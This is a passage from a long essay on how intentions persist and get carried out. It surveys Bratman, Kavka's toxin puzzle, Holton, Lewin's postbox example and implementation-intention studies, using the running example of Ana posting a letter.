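Bratman considers deriving this from the role of intentions in settling questions. Intentions are supposed to hold activities together over time, so governing oneself over time would mean letting them do so. But he sees a gap in this argument, because intentions may be supposed to play this role only while the person judges that her reasons *strongly* favour the plan, and the student never judged that.

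Bratman therefore compares following through on a plan to acting with someone else. When two people carry a sofa upstairs, each intends that they do it partly because of the other's intention, and each adjusts to how the other is lifting. Similarly, on Monday Ana intends to post a letter through the intention she will have on Thursday. On Thursday, she intends to post it to follow through on Monday's intention, and she uses the stamp she bought as part of the plan. In a metaphorical sense, she is acting together with herself. Bratman says the comparison is only partial, because what Ana does on Thursday can't affect what she did on Monday. He means it to explain why people care about keeping their activities connected, and so why they lose something when they break the connection for no reason.

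Shemmer (2025) explains in *Synchronic Plan Rationality* that Bratman's defence of planning norms is meant to show that people have a reason to comply with them on each occasion, not merely a reason to be the sort of person who generally complies. The reason is *pro tanto*, meaning that it counts in favour of complying but can be outweighed by other reasons.

In 2019, Tenenbaum granted that the value of self-governance supports norms that apply at a single time, such as consistency among one's present plans, but denied that it supports norms about keeping a plan over time. Bratman replies in *Planning, time, and self-governance* that it supports both, and that valuing one's self-governance over time needn't lead to bootstrapping. Shemmer disputes what Tenenbaum granted, arguing that self-governance can't give people a reason to be consistent on *every* occasion, even at a single time. He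 still thinks people have general reasons to be consistent, and that these are enough for Bratman's larger claim that plans are central to practical thought.

Bruxvoort (2023), in *Resolution and Resolve*, quotes Sarah Paul's observation that most people value spontaneity, losing control and leaving things to chance, as well as self-governance. Someone who values these things may lose nothing overall by switching. Bratman can accept this, since he claims only that there is a pro tanto reason to keep an intention. But that reason may then be very weak in just the cases where there is no other reason to keep it. A student who abandons the Free French on a whim has plausibly lost some control over his life, but it is much less plausible that Ana has if she wanders home along Church Street.

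### The toxin puzzle

In *The Toxin Puzzle* (1983), the philosopher Gregory Kavka describes a case in which the reasons for forming an intention differ from the reasons for carrying it out. A billionaire offers someone a vial of toxin that will make her painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. He will pay her a million dollars tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, she *intends* to drink it tomorrow afternoon. She doesn't have to drink the toxin to get the money, which will be in her account hours before she is due to drink it.

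| At midnight | The next afternoon | Result |
|---|---|---|
| She intends to drink | She drinks | A million dollars and a day of illness |
| She intends to drink | She doesn't drink | A million dollars and no illness |
| She doesn't intend to drink | She drinks | No money and a day of illness |
| She doesn't intend to drink | She doesn't drink | No money and no illness |

By the afternoon, she either has the money or she doesn't, and drinking can't change that, so she does better by leaving the vial alone. She can work this out at midnight, so if she is thinking clearly, she expects to have no reason to drink when the time comes. It therefore seems that she can't intend to drink, however much she wants the million. In *What on Earth Was I Thinking?*, Hinchman lists the workarounds that the billionaire forbids. She can't arrange for a machine to administer the toxin, make a side bet that would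 give her a reason to drink, or rely on ignorance or obvious irrationality.

If the billionaire were paying her to drink, she would have no difficulty. She could intend to drink, expect to feel reluctant when she saw the vial, and remind herself of the money.

### The second beer

Bruxvoort retells Bratman's example of a woman who likes to read after dinner and also loves good beer. If she has more than one beer, she can't concentrate on her book. Before dinner, she prefers one beer and the book to several beers and no book, so she decides to stop at one. After the first beer, she briefly prefers a second beer to the book, though she isn't compelled to drink it. The same thing happens every evening.

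Most philosophers who discuss these cases want to say that she should stop at one beer and leave the toxin alone. Simple theories tend to get one of the cases wrong. If it is always rational to do what one prefers at the time, she should drink the second beer. If it is always rational to carry out an intention that it was good to form, she should drink the toxin.

Bratman separates them by asking how she will look back. As Hinchman sets out this *no-regret condition*, it concerns what she expects to feel at "plan's end", when the plan is over and her attitude to it has settled:

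- In the temptation case, she expects that she won't regret following through and that she will regret not following through.
- In the toxin case, she expects that she will regret following through and that she won't regret not following through.

At bedtime, the woman who stopped at one beer is glad she read her book, and she would have been sorry if she had drunk a second. This supports keeping her intention even though at dinner she prefers the second beer. The woman who drinks the toxin wishes at bedtime that she had poured it away, since she would have had the million dollars anyway. The condition therefore gives her no support for drinking. Because she can foresee this at midnight, the condition also explains why she can't form the intention to drink.

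The condition also works reasonably well for Ana's gloom on Thursday. If she expects to be glad by the weekend that she renewed the lease, the condition supports posting the letter, even if she would decide against posting it at six o'clock. If she has discovered she can't afford the rent, she will still regret in the spring that she renewed, and the condition gives her no reason to go ahead.

It is less clear why a feeling she doesn't yet have should matter to her now. Bratman answers that planners see themselves as people who exist and act over time, which he thinks involves some concern for how they will later view what they are doing. The woman at dinner can count her preference at bedtime as hers, and needn't treat the one she has after the first beer as the only one that represents what she wants. She might also see that she would do badly by drinking a second beer every evening. Bratman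 regards such general assessments as common and important, but he denies that willpower fundamentally depends on them. She could have good reason to stop at one beer even if she faced the temptation only once.

### Hinchman on trusting one's earlier self

Hinchman accepts the outline of Bratman's solution but thinks the condition is wrong if taken literally. Any action can turn out badly in ways nobody foresaw, so Ana can't be required to expect that she will never regret posting the letter. The relevant regret has to be about how she acted, given what she could expect at the time.

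Expected regret can also be irrelevant. Suppose a man is about to join a cult that he knows will make him hate his parents for the rest of his life. He loves them now, so he plans to spend a week showing them his love before he joins. He expects to regret the week permanently. This clearly doesn't prevent him from intending it, although on a literal reading it should, as it does in the toxin case. Or suppose a woman expects to become as bitter as her parents, who now condemn nearly everything they did when they were young. That prospect may trouble her, but it needn't stop her from making plans.

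Hinchman concludes that plan's end is a point of view that people project when they form an intention, not necessarily one they expect to occupy. They must not foresee that, from this point of view, they would *fairly* regret having trusted themselves. He calls this "trust-regret" and expresses it with the question "What on earth was I thinking?" A person who drank the toxin would ask herself that, even though she would be pleased with the million dollars. Nobody at the projected plan's end would ask it about the week with the parents.

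Hinchman bases his answer to the puzzle about Ana on this idea. When she forms an intention, she is in effect telling a story about her Thursday self to an audience, a still later self who will look back on the whole episode. If she expects the story to make sense to that later self, she can expect to follow it on Thursday without having to agree with it again. Hinchman compares her to an actor who makes a scene work by imagining how it will feel to someone watching it through to the end.

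Hinchman uses an observation by the psychologist Daniel Stern to show how an influence can operate without being noticed. A nine-month-old baby was playing excitedly with a toy when his mother jiggled his bottom to match his excitement. He went on playing as if nothing had happened. When Stern asked her to jiggle too slowly or too energetically, the baby stopped and looked round. Hinchman suggests that children gradually learn to supply this matching response for themselves by imagining how they will later feel about what they are doing. On this view, Ana posts the letter without noticing her earlier self's influence because nothing has gone wrong with that influence.

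Hinchman also disagrees with Bratman about self-governance. He describes a drug addict who has resolved to give up, then plans to buy drugs "just one more time", and loses his nerve at his dealer's door because the dealer frightens him. The plan may not express where the addict really stands, but if he runs away out of fear, he still fails to follow through on it. If so, an intention can be rationally stable without being self-governed.

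The story explains how Ana could *expect* her Thursday self to comply, which is Hinchman's main aim. He says he only sketches why it is rational for her to comply when Thursday comes. Fair regret also raises a difficulty, because whether Ana could fairly regret trusting Monday's decision seems to depend partly on whether it was reasonable to trust it, which is the puzzle itself. Extending Stern's observation of a mother and her baby to one adult at two different times is a hypothesis that the observation doesn't test.

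### Plans that were worth adopting

Some philosophers accept that a rational person would drink the toxin. David Gauthier thinks that a person should compare how well she can expect to do by continuing with a plan with how well she could have expected to do if she had never adopted it. If continuing is better, the plan is "confirmed", a term Altner quotes. The woman with the vial can expect a million dollars and a day of illness if she continues, and she would have had neither without the plan. By this test her plan is confirmed, and she should drink.

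On this view, an agent should still abandon some plans. If Ana hears on Wednesday that the council will demolish her building, she should stop, because continuing is worse than never having decided to renew. In cases of temptation, the result depends on which preferences the agent uses in the comparison. Altner's formulation uses those the agent had when forming the intention. Before dinner, the woman who likes beer prefers one beer and a book to any alternative, so she should stop at one.

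Hinchman considers Gauthier's result about the toxin implausible. By the afternoon, the woman has had hours to reflect that the money is already hers, and she could keep it without becoming ill. Gauthier's comparison leaves out the option of keeping the money and pouring the toxin away, because she couldn't have planned on that at midnight. But in the afternoon she can see that this option is available.

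McClennen's view that people have to coordinate with their later selves leads to a similar position. Bratman quotes him as looking for "a fair bargain between one's different, time-defined selves". In the toxin case, the terms might be that the midnight self forms the intention and the afternoon self drinks the toxin in return for the million. Bratman objects that each party to a bargain must be able to respond to whether the other keeps its side, which the midnight self can't do because it is gone by the afternoon.

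That is a good objection to taking the bargain literally, but McClennen could drop the metaphor and still argue that people who keep to such plans end up richer. They do, but she already has the benefit of being such a person by the time she picks up the vial, and drinking it would only make her ill.

### Whether resolutions can hold off temptation

A resolution is an intention formed partly to withstand desires one expects to have later. According to Holton, it consists of an intention to do something and a second intention not to let the first be deflected. Someone who resolves to give up smoking intends both to give it up and to stick to that intention when she wants a cigarette. The second intention is meant to keep her from reconsidering the first.

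Holton thinks that temptation often changes what people judge to be best, as well as what they want. He discusses experiments in which children could ring a bell to get a sweet straight away. On his interpretation, the sweet captures their attention and gives them a strong urge to ring. They then realise that they are likely to give in, and come to think that ringing is the better choice. A person in this state can't rely on her judgement to resist temptation, so she would do better not to reopen the question.

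Holton therefore doesn't claim, as Gauthier does, that someone who reconsiders in the afternoon should decide to drink the toxin. He agrees with Bratman that she can't form the intention to drink it if the offer is unique. But he imagines a perverse god who gives the necessities of life only to people who intend to undergo pointless suffering afterwards. He argues that it would be rational in such a world to train oneself, and one's children, not to reconsider these intentions. People could then form them and rationally carry them out. Hinchman replies that making toxin cases common doesn't change any one of them. In each, a person can foresee feeling like an idiot for having made herself ill when she could have reconsidered without losing anything.

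Tenenbaum has a more general doubt about requirements to ignore one's own reasoning. A person who knows she calculates badly may sensibly trust a friend's arithmetic over her own, because this makes her more likely to get the right answer. She needs no special requirement on intentions to do so. Such a requirement would have to apply even when she did not think reconsidering made her more likely to go wrong, and he doubts that a coherent person could follow it. He admits that he comes close to caricaturing his opponents. The ordinary explanation may be enough for the woman at dinner, since she knows from other evenings how the first beer affects her judgement.

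Other critics doubt that resolutions work as Holton describes. As Bruxvoort explains it, Alida Liberman argues that temptation undermines both the first intention and the second, which is the intention not to reconsider the first. Suppose someone has resolved to turn off the television and write a paper, but badly wants to know what happens in the next episode. Her curiosity seems to her a reason to watch it, and so a reason to intend to watch it. It therefore also seems a reason to reconsider her intention to write, and in turn to reconsider her intention *not* to reconsider.

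Liberman proposes that a resolution combines an intention with a desire not to reconsider it. She thinks this desire can survive temptation because it has separate support. Someone may lose her desire to avoid doughnuts when a colleague brings in a box, but still want to be a person who carries out her plans.

Bruxvoort finds this no more secure. On her view, a tempting desire presents reasons, rather than acting as a blind force, and makes those reasons seem more important than they are. When a friend invites Bri to her favourite restaurant on the weekend she had resolved to save money, Bri thinks about the company, the food and not having to wash up. Her wish to be effective is one more consideration, and probably not a vivid one. It is also easy to discount, since an effective person doesn't keep every resolution. A runner who follows her training plan too rigidly, for example, is likely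 to injure herself. Bruxvoort concludes that neither a second intention nor a second desire can simply hold off the reasons that temptation presents.

She makes a good case that resolutions aren't reliable, but as she acknowledges, neither Holton nor Liberman claims that they always succeed. How often they succeed is a question for experiments. She also mostly leaves aside whether a person who now prefers the second beer has reason to act on her earlier decision. Even if the woman at dinner usually gave in, Bratman could still be right that she had better reason to stop.

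Bruxvoort advises becoming someone who is less often tempted, and wanting the goal itself rather than wanting to be resolute. A person who enjoys running will find it easier to train for a marathon than one who is doing it on a dare. Failing that, one can change the plan or the circumstances. In her example, Vinny has resolved to work on Saturday, but his friends invite him to his favourite vineyard that day. If he predicts that he will give in and therefore accepts at once, he has treated his conduct as something to forecast rather than decide. He could instead do the work on Friday evening and go to the vineyard on Saturday, or arrange to have dinner with his spouse on Saturday so that he has no time for the trip.

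## How the intended moment is recognised

By Thursday afternoon Ana's letter is stamped and in her bag. All week her intention to post it has had little effect on what she was doing from one minute to the next, but at about six it has to make her stop at a postbox. She will be thinking about supper, and nobody will prompt her. According to *Prospective memories in the wild*, all tasks of this kind require people to interrupt what they are doing at the right moment, without a reminder.

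Prestwich (2015) says in *Implementation intentions* that intentions signal the end of deliberation about a behaviour. But people often don't do what they have decided to do. In 2002 the psychologist Paschal Sheeran combined ten meta-analyses, which are statistical summaries of many studies, and found an average correlation of 0.53 between what people said they intended and what they later did. Differences in intention therefore accounted for about 28 per cent (0.53 squared) of the differences in behaviour. Some of the people who failed to act had changed their minds or met an obstacle, while others still meant to act but let the moment go by.

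### Three kinds of occasion

On Thursday, Ana has to recognise whichever cue she chose on Monday, which could be a time, an event, or just a good opportunity.

| What Ana intends | What she has to notice | What she has to judge | How she can miss it |
|---|---|---|---|
| To post the letter at six on Thursday | The day and the hour | Very little | She is absorbed in something else at six |
| To post it when she reaches the postbox in Mill Street | The postbox | That this is the box she meant | She walks past without thinking of the letter |
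| To post it when a suitable opportunity comes | That she could post it here | Whether this chance is good enough | No chance ever seems good enough |

Six o'clock is certain to come, but it looks just like five to six, so Ana needs a clock or a good sense of time to recognise it. A postbox is easier to notice because it is red and on her route, but she may never reach it if a colleague drives her home by another road. She can also see the box clearly and fail to connect it with the letter.

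Suitable opportunities don't all look alike. If Ana intends to post a letter and passes a postbox on Tuesday in heavy rain, with the letter at the bottom of a full bag, she could post it there or wait. To choose sensibly, she has to compare this chance with later ones she can only guess at. *Being Present in Action* (Triberti and Riva, 2016) discusses a more extreme case, in which someone intends to take revenge for an insult. He can't act on that intention until he finds a situation in which a particular act, such as fighting a duel, would be his revenge.

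Many ordinary intentions combine a time with an event. If Ana intends to do something "on Thursday, on my way home", she has to keep track of the day and then look out for the trip home.

### "Not now" and "not at all"

Judging that the occasion has come is different from judging whether to act. A colleague who thinks Ana is foolish to renew her lease can still tell her that it is six o'clock or point out the postbox in Mill Street, and she can believe him without defending her decision. She can judge whether the moment has come from the clock or the street, without reconsidering the rent and the short walk to work.

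The colleague can't help so easily if she has decided to post the letter when it suits her. Whether it is worth stopping in the rain depends on how much the letter matters and how tiresome the errand is. She weighed those things on Monday, and now she considers them again as reasons for waiting.

In a lecture published in 1991, the economist George Akerlof recalled that while he was living in India, his friend Joseph Stiglitz left a box of clothes with him to send to America. Akerlof expected the job to take a whole working day. Every morning for more than eight months, he decided to send the box the next morning.

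His explanation is that a cost people would have to bear today seems larger than the same cost tomorrow. Let *c* be the cost of doing the job, *d* the fraction by which it seems larger on the day itself, and *x* the cost of each day's delay. Doing the job today feels like *c* + *dc*, while doing it tomorrow looks like *c* + *x*. A person therefore puts it off whenever

dc > x

Suppose a job takes 60 minutes, feels 10 per cent worse on the day it is done, and each day's delay is as bad as 2 more minutes of work. Doing the job today feels like 66 minutes of work and doing it tomorrow looks like 62, so it seems better to wait. The comparison is the same the next day. After 240 days, the delays are as bad as 480 minutes of work, eight times as much as the job itself.

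Someone in this position never decides against the job. He meets Broome's requirement on persistence, since he still has the intention, and he hasn't reconsidered it in Bratman's sense either. But he gives the dullness of the job another hearing every morning, and every morning it wins. The effect is much the same as if he had dropped the plan. (Akerlof's model concerns costs, but doubts can do the same work. If Ana is uneasy about the rent, she may find it suspiciously easy to think that this isn't a good moment.)

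Waiting is often sensible, for example when it is raining and the rain will stop. A rough test is whether the reason for waiting applies to this moment in particular. Rain does, and so does having left the stamp at home. But a boring errand will be just as boring on Friday, so boredom is a reason against running the errand at all. Means-end coherence also limits waiting, because once Ana believes that this is her last chance to post the letter in time, she can't coherently intend to post it and wait for a better chance. This limit helps only if she knows which chance is the last.

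### Why Ana must come to think "now"

Suppose Ana has believed all week that she is to post the letter at six on Thursday, the time she chose. At six on Thursday she is sitting at her desk, still believing it. This belief was already true on Tuesday, but it didn't make her get up then. To act, she also has to realise that it *is* six on Thursday.

In a 1979 paper, the American philosopher John Perry discussed "essential indexicals". An indexical is a word like "I", "here" or "now", whose reference depends on who uses it, where and when. Perry describes a professor who wants to be on time for a department meeting and knows that it starts at noon. At noon he is sitting motionless in his office, and then he suddenly gets up. He has learned nothing new about the schedule, but he has come to believe that the meeting starts *now*.

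More information of the other sort can't replace the "now" in the professor's belief. He could know the date, the room and the position of the sun at noon and still sit there if he didn't realise that it was now noon. Perry concludes that the way the professor believes the facts, and not just which facts he believes, explains his behaviour. The same applies to events. Ana may know that there is a postbox at the corner of Mill Street, but to use it she has to recognise that she is at that corner and that this is the box.

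In *The Inessential Indexical*, Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever doubt that indexicals have any special role here. People can fail to act because they don't realise that two descriptions fit one thing, even when neither description contains an indexical. And a heating system can switch on at six without having any thoughts about the present. But the state of its clock at six differs from its state at five. Something in Ana also has to change at six, and that change has to depend on the time. She needn't say "now" to herself, or even notice thinking it. Chiara Brozzo bases an argument about present-directed intentions on this need to keep track of time.

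Triberti and Riva, following the philosopher Elisabeth Pacherie, describe how the intention then changes. "I will post it on Thursday" can stay fairly abstract, but "now I will post it" has to be anchored in Ana's current situation, including the particular box and slot in front of her and the hand she has free.

### Lewin on the letter and the postbox

None of this explains why seeing a postbox would remind Ana of her letter. In the early twentieth century, the German psychologist Narziß Ach proposed that forming an intention links the idea of an occasion with the idea of an act. Gollwitzer and Liu (1995) write in *Wiederaufnahme* that, in Ach's theory, this link causes the act when the person encounters the occasion.

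Kurt Lewin, who worked in Berlin before emigrating to the United States, attacked the theory in 1926, in a long article whose title means "Intention, Will and Need". He used the example of a man who has a letter to post and decides to do it when he passes the postbox on his way to the office. Brown (1929), in *The Methods of Kurt Lewin in the Psychology of Action and Affection*, retells the story with three different outcomes:

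- The man posts the letter. He passes the same box ten more times that day without thinking of it.
- A friend drops in and takes the letter. The man feels no urge to post anything when he passes the box, although he never did what he had imagined doing.
- He plans to give the letter to a friend, who doesn't turn up. He posts it himself on his way to the office, although he had coupled the letter with the friend and not with the box.

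If the coupling caused the act, posting the letter should have strengthened the coupling, and the man should then have felt like posting something every time he passed. In the second version the coupling exists but has no effect, and in the third he acts without it.

Lewin proposed instead that forming an intention creates a tension, which pushes a person to fulfil the purpose and disappears once it is met. He called this state a "quasi-need" because it works much as hunger does. Eder and Dignath (2021), in *Associations do not energize behavior*, illustrate his view with an apple, which prompts a hungry person to eat but not a full one. In the same way, a postbox prompts Ana to post her letter for as long as the letter needs posting. So do occasions she never thought of on Monday, such as meeting a friend going to the post office. Lewin also expected a strong quasi-need to make people look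 for occasions, and sometimes act before the planned one arrives.

The psychologist J. J. Gibson took the opposite view, that a person always sees a postbox as something for posting letters in, whether or not she has a letter. Nanay disagrees, arguing that what people intend to do affects what they attend to, which in turn affects how the brain processes what they see. He relies on an experiment by Tjerk Gutteling and colleagues, in which participants kept their eyes on one point while preparing either to grasp an object or to point at it. Activity in the early visual areas of the brain differed between the two, even though the image on the retina was the same. This supports Lewin's general idea, but only for an action the person is about to perform, so it doesn't show whether Ana saw postboxes differently on Tuesday.

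Lewin's student Maria Ovsiankina tested the idea of a tension by interrupting people. She gave 28 participants tasks such as modelling figures, solving riddles and untangling yarn. Sometimes she interrupted them by dropping a box of nails and asking for help picking them up, and afterwards they always went back to what they had been doing. When she interrupted them by setting another task, they returned to the first one 78 per cent of the time, usually within 20 seconds. Some participants secretly went back even though she had told them not to.

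According to Gollwitzer and Liu, Ach's theory predicts that people won't resume an interrupted task, because a half-finished task isn't the occasion they linked to the act. They add that Ovsiankina reported no significance tests and that her paper gives too little detail for anyone to calculate them. Kate Lissner, another of Lewin's students, found that people resumed less often if the interrupting task served the same aim as the first. For example, someone translating from English to show off a talent for languages could satisfy that aim by translating from French.

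These experiments fit Lewin's account better than Ach's, but the interruptions lasted between a minute and an hour, so the results give little reason to think that a tension lasts from Monday to Thursday while someone does other things. Lewin also had to explain why people with letters to post walk past postboxes. One of his suggestions was that they have already discharged the tension in some other way. For example, someone who writes herself a note may then stop thinking about the errand, as if writing the note had completed it. If so, Ana should leave the note where she will see it at the right time.

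### The Rubicon model

Heinz Heckhausen, a German psychologist of motivation, thought that Lewin had lost something important by treating an intention as one more need. The title of an essay he published on Lewin in 1987 speaks of a Rubicon that has been filled in. The Rubicon is the river that Julius Caesar crossed in 49 BC, committing himself to civil war. Heckhausen and his colleague Peter Gollwitzer used it as an image for the step from weighing wishes to pursuing a goal. They divided the course of an action into four phases:

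1. In the *predecisional* phase, a person compares her wishes by how desirable and how feasible they are. It ends when she decides.
2. In the *preactional* phase, she plans when, where and how to act, and waits for an opportunity. It ends when she starts.
3. In the *actional* phase, she carries the action through.
4. In the *postactional* phase, she compares the result with what she wanted.

In the Rubicon model, Ana has been in the preactional phase since Monday evening, when she formed her intention. Whether she starts at a given moment depends on how committed she is and how favourable the moment is, and on how both compare with those for anything else she could start then. So she might walk past a postbox because she is hurrying to catch a bus.

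Heckhausen and Gollwitzer predicted that people who were still deciding would be in a "deliberative mindset", open to information and fairly even-handed. Once they had decided, they would shift to an "implemental mindset", thinking mainly about how to carry out the decision and becoming less receptive to arguments about whether to proceed.

In an experiment that Gollwitzer, Heckhausen and Birgit Steller published in 1990, some students thought over a personal decision they hadn't yet made, such as whether to move out of their parents' home. Others planned how to carry out a project they had already decided on. All of them then wrote endings for fairy tales in which the main character faced a dilemma. The students who had been deliberating were more likely to have the character weigh the options, and those who had been planning were more likely to have the character act. In a second experiment,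 people remembered other people's thoughts better when those thoughts matched their own stage, deliberating or planning.

In a different test in 1989, Gollwitzer and Ronald Kinney asked participants to find out whether pressing a button controlled a light, which came on just as often when they didn't press it. When the light came on often, people in an implemental mindset greatly overestimated their control, while people in a deliberative mindset judged it more accurately.

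These results suggest that settling a question changes how people think as well as what they think about, roughly as Bratman's account of habits of nonreconsideration would predict. They also suggest that a person who has just been planning may overrate her chances. But the experimenters measured these effects minutes after the exercise, often on tasks unrelated to the decision, and Ana's attitude to her lease on Wednesday is a very different case. Psychologists also don't fully understand the processes involved. *Changing behavior using the model of action phases* (Keller, Gollwitzer and Sheeran, 2020) discusses studies that might fill these gaps.

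### Remembering at the right time

*Prospective memory* is psychologists' term for remembering to carry out an intended action. Ana needs it to think of the letter when she is in Mill Street rather than in bed, whereas remembering that the letter exists is ordinary memory.

Researchers distinguish *event-based* tasks from *time-based* ones. *An Impairment of Prospective Memory in Mild Alzheimer's Disease* describes a test in a virtual town that includes both. For the event-based tasks, participants had to buy a book of stamps at the post office and make a dentist's appointment at the first car park. For the time-based task, they had to take medication every two minutes. The post office is a natural prompt for buying stamps, but the car park has no obvious connection to a dentist. Experimenters nearly always specify the cue in advance, so laboratory work is much less informative about opportunities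 that people have to judge for themselves.

In time-based tasks people have to check the clock, and they can be rather good at choosing when to check. In 1985 Stephen Ceci and Urie Bronfenbrenner asked children to take cupcakes out of the oven after half an hour and let them play a video game in the meantime. At home, the children checked the clock often at first, then hardly at all, then often again as the time approached. The early checks seem to have helped them set their sense of time, so they could forget about the clock in the middle.

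Two main accounts explain how people notice the cue in event-based tasks. They may *monitor* for it, as Ana would if she looked down every street for a postbox. Or the cue may bring the intention to mind when they aren't looking for it, which psychologists call *spontaneous retrieval*. *Strategic offloading of delayed intentions into the external environment* describes current theories as allowing a flexible balance between the two. In one of the best known, Mark McDaniel and Gilles Einstein's multiprocess theory, the balance depends on the cue, the intention, the person and whatever else she is doing.

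In the standard experiment, participants work on an *ongoing task*, such as sorting digits, and have to press a special key whenever a certain symbol, the cue, appears. They usually sort the digits more slowly than people who have no cue to watch for. Kurtz, Scherbaum and colleagues (2022), in *Dissociating sub-processes of aftereffects of completed intentions*, explain that how much they slow down depends heavily on whether the cue is *focal*, meaning that the ongoing task already involves the processing needed to detect it. If participants are deciding whether strings of letters are words, the word "fish" is a focal cue, since they have to read each word anyway. The syllable "tor" isn't, because they would have to search inside each word for it. Focal cues often slow people down little or not at all. For Ana, the postbox would be something like a focal cue if it were the landmark where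 she turned left, and less like one if it stood across the road.

Psychologists disagree about why monitoring for a cue slows people's responses on the ongoing task. One view is that monitoring uses attention that the task also needs. Another is that people deliberately respond a little later, to give themselves time to notice a cue before they answer out of habit. Researchers can in principle test these views with mathematical models of reaction times, because the first predicts that people take in information more slowly and the second that they wait for more of it before responding. Some studies found only the second effect and others found both. Kurtz and colleagues tracked how participants moved a computer mouse as they answered, and concluded that deliberate delay was the more likely explanation.

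People miss cues more often when the ongoing task demands more of their attention. Shayne Loft and Roger Remington found that forcing participants to wait 0.4 to 1.6 seconds before each response made them better at noticing cues. How people form the intention also matters. In eight experiments, *Thought probes during prospective memory encoding* found that spending longer forming an intention made little difference, but that people were more likely to remember a more specific intention, with little or no loss of performance on the ongoing task.

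So Ana could easily miss the postbox if she were on the phone in Mill Street, even though there was nothing wrong with her deliberation or her commitment. Someone who keeps deciding that tomorrow would be better also fails to post the letter, but makes a different mistake.

### Acting on a finished intention

In Lewin's example, a man who had posted a letter passed the postbox ten times without thinking of the letter. Later experiments suggest that intentions sometimes still affect people after they have carried them out.

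To test this, researchers tell participants that the special task is over, then show them the old symbol again while they carry on sorting digits. They compare responses to it with responses to an equally odd symbol that never meant anything. People typically respond more slowly to the old symbol, and sometimes they press the key they no longer need to press, which psychologists call a *commission error*. *The Effect of Implementation Intentions on Prospective Memory Commission Errors* gives the everyday example of buying bread twice.

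The mouse movements that Kurtz and colleagues recorded suggest that participants begin the old response by reflex when they see the old cue, then check themselves and correct the movement. When they fail to correct it, they make a commission error. Having to watch for the cue to a new intention made them readier to start the old response and slower to correct it.

This counts against Lewin's claim that reaching the goal simply removes the readiness to act. It also partly supports Ach's coupling, since the cue can start a response that no longer serves any purpose. But the cue usually causes a brief delay rather than a mistake, so fulfilling the intention clearly has some effect.

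People sometimes act on an intention even after it has been cancelled. In *The role of cue salience in prospective memory commission errors*, participants learned of a special task, but the experimenters cancelled it before any of its cues appeared. When the cues then appeared, some people responded anyway, and more did so when a red or blue background made the cues stand out. Lewin's theory would lead us to expect these errors, because the participants had never fulfilled the purpose. It would also predict fewer errors from people who had already carried out the task. In 2013, Julie Bugg and Michael Scullin found that people who had performed the action several times did stop more easily than people who had never had the chance.

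### If-then plans

On Monday Ana could have told herself, "When I reach the postbox in Mill Street, I'll take out the letter and post it." Gollwitzer calls such a plan an *implementation intention*. Its "if" part specifies the situation, and its "then" part specifies the response. Gollwitzer and Oettingen (2011) contrast it with a *goal intention*, which specifies only what the person wants to achieve. In their account, Ana strongly links the situation and the response in her mind, and so delegates to the postbox control over starting the action.

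An if-then plan is supposed to help Ana notice the postbox more readily, because she has it in mind as a cue, and start to act without having to think about whether this is a good moment. The plan replaces "when a suitable opportunity comes" with a specified event, which removes the daily judgement that let Akerlof put off the box. This looks a lot like Ach's coupling, and Eder and Dignath describe the research on if-then plans as a modern interpretation of his hypothesis.

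Gollwitzer and Veronika Brandstätter published one of the best-known experiments in 1997. Before the Christmas holidays, they asked students in Germany to write a report on how they spent Christmas Eve, finish it within 48 hours of that evening, and send it in. Half of the students also filled in a questionnaire on which they chose exactly when and where they would write. About three quarters of this group wrote their reports in time, compared with about a third of the students who hadn't chosen a time and place.

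This is a good test of an intention held for days, because the students were at home, busy, and out of the experimenters' sight. But it doesn't fully isolate the link between situation and response. Telling a researcher when you will do something may feel like making an appointment, and students who did so might have tried harder for that reason.

Another experiment by the same group, published in 2001, partly deals with this worry. The researchers asked patients in opiate withdrawal to write a short CV by the end of the day. Half the patients planned when and where they would write it, and the other half planned when and where they would have lunch. Most of those who had planned the CV handed it in and none of the others did, though the groups were very small.

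Gollwitzer and Sheeran's *Implementation Intentions and Goal Achievement* (2006) combined 94 independent tests with over 8,000 participants and found that if-then plans had an average effect of *d* = 0.65 on goal achievement. The statistic *d* is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individuals vary. If results are normally distributed, the average person with an if-then plan did better than about 74 per cent of the people without one.

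*The when and how of planning* (Sheeran, Listrom and Gollwitzer, 2025; first published online in 2024) combines 642 tests. The effects ranged from 0.27 to 0.66, depending on whether the outcome was a thought, a feeling or a behaviour. They were larger when the plan had an explicit if-then form, when participants were highly motivated to reach the goal, and when they rehearsed the plan. These are mostly comparisons between studies, and studies that used an if-then format may have differed from the rest in other ways.

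The finding about motivation bears on the old dispute between Ach and Lewin. If linking a cue to a response were enough to produce the action, how strongly people wanted the goal should matter little. It seems to matter, so the link probably helps people act on a purpose they already have rather than giving them one.

Large field trials have tended to find much smaller effects. In 2011 Katherine Milkman and colleagues reported a trial with 3,272 employees of an American company that offered free flu vaccinations at work. All received a letter giving the times of the clinics. Among those whose letter had no planning prompt, 33.1 per cent came for a vaccination. A prompt to write down a date and time raised this by 4.2 percentage points, a *d* of only about 0.1. A prompt to write down just the date made no statistically significant difference. Part of the explanation is surely that the letters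 went to everyone, including people who had no intention of being vaccinated, whom a plan could not help, and people who never wrote a plan down.

A 2018 trial by Mariana Carrera and colleagues is harder to explain in this way. They asked some members of a gym to choose the days and times at which they would exercise over the next two weeks, and asked a control group to record their past visits instead. Most of the 877 participants thought planning was helpful, and those asked to make plans did so, but planning did not increase how often they came. One possible reason is that exercise requires a person to respond to the cue again and again, often when she doesn't feel like it. Posting a letter is a single act, like having a vaccination, so the modest benefit in Milkman's trial is perhaps the better guide to what Ana could expect.

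Specific plans also have drawbacks. Bugg, Scullin and McDaniel found in 2013 that people who had formed implementation intentions made more commission errors, carrying out the planned action after the task was over. E. J. Masicampo and Roy Baumeister reported in 2012 that people with a specific plan were less likely to take an unexpected opportunity to reach the same goal in another way. If Ana has planned to post her letter in the box in Mill Street, she may walk past the one outside her office and then find the Mill Street box taped shut.

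## The intention at the time of acting

At six on Thursday Ana is standing in front of the postbox in Mill Street. She takes the letter out of her bag, pushes it into the slot and lets go when she feels it drop. She decided three days ago to post it, has kept to that decision and has recognised that the time has come. But something still has to start her arm moving, guide it and stop it once the letter is in the box.

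*Towards a dynamic theory of intentions* (Pacherie, 2006) groups the functions that philosophers have attributed to intentions by whether they come before or during the action. Before the action, an intention ends deliberation, prompts planning about means and helps with coordination. The intention then starts the movement and sustains it until the end. It also guides the movement by representing the goal and a way of reaching it, and enables the person to detect and correct mistakes. The older view that a desire and a belief cause the action explains at best how the action begins, not how Ana guides her hand to the slot.

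### Starting to act

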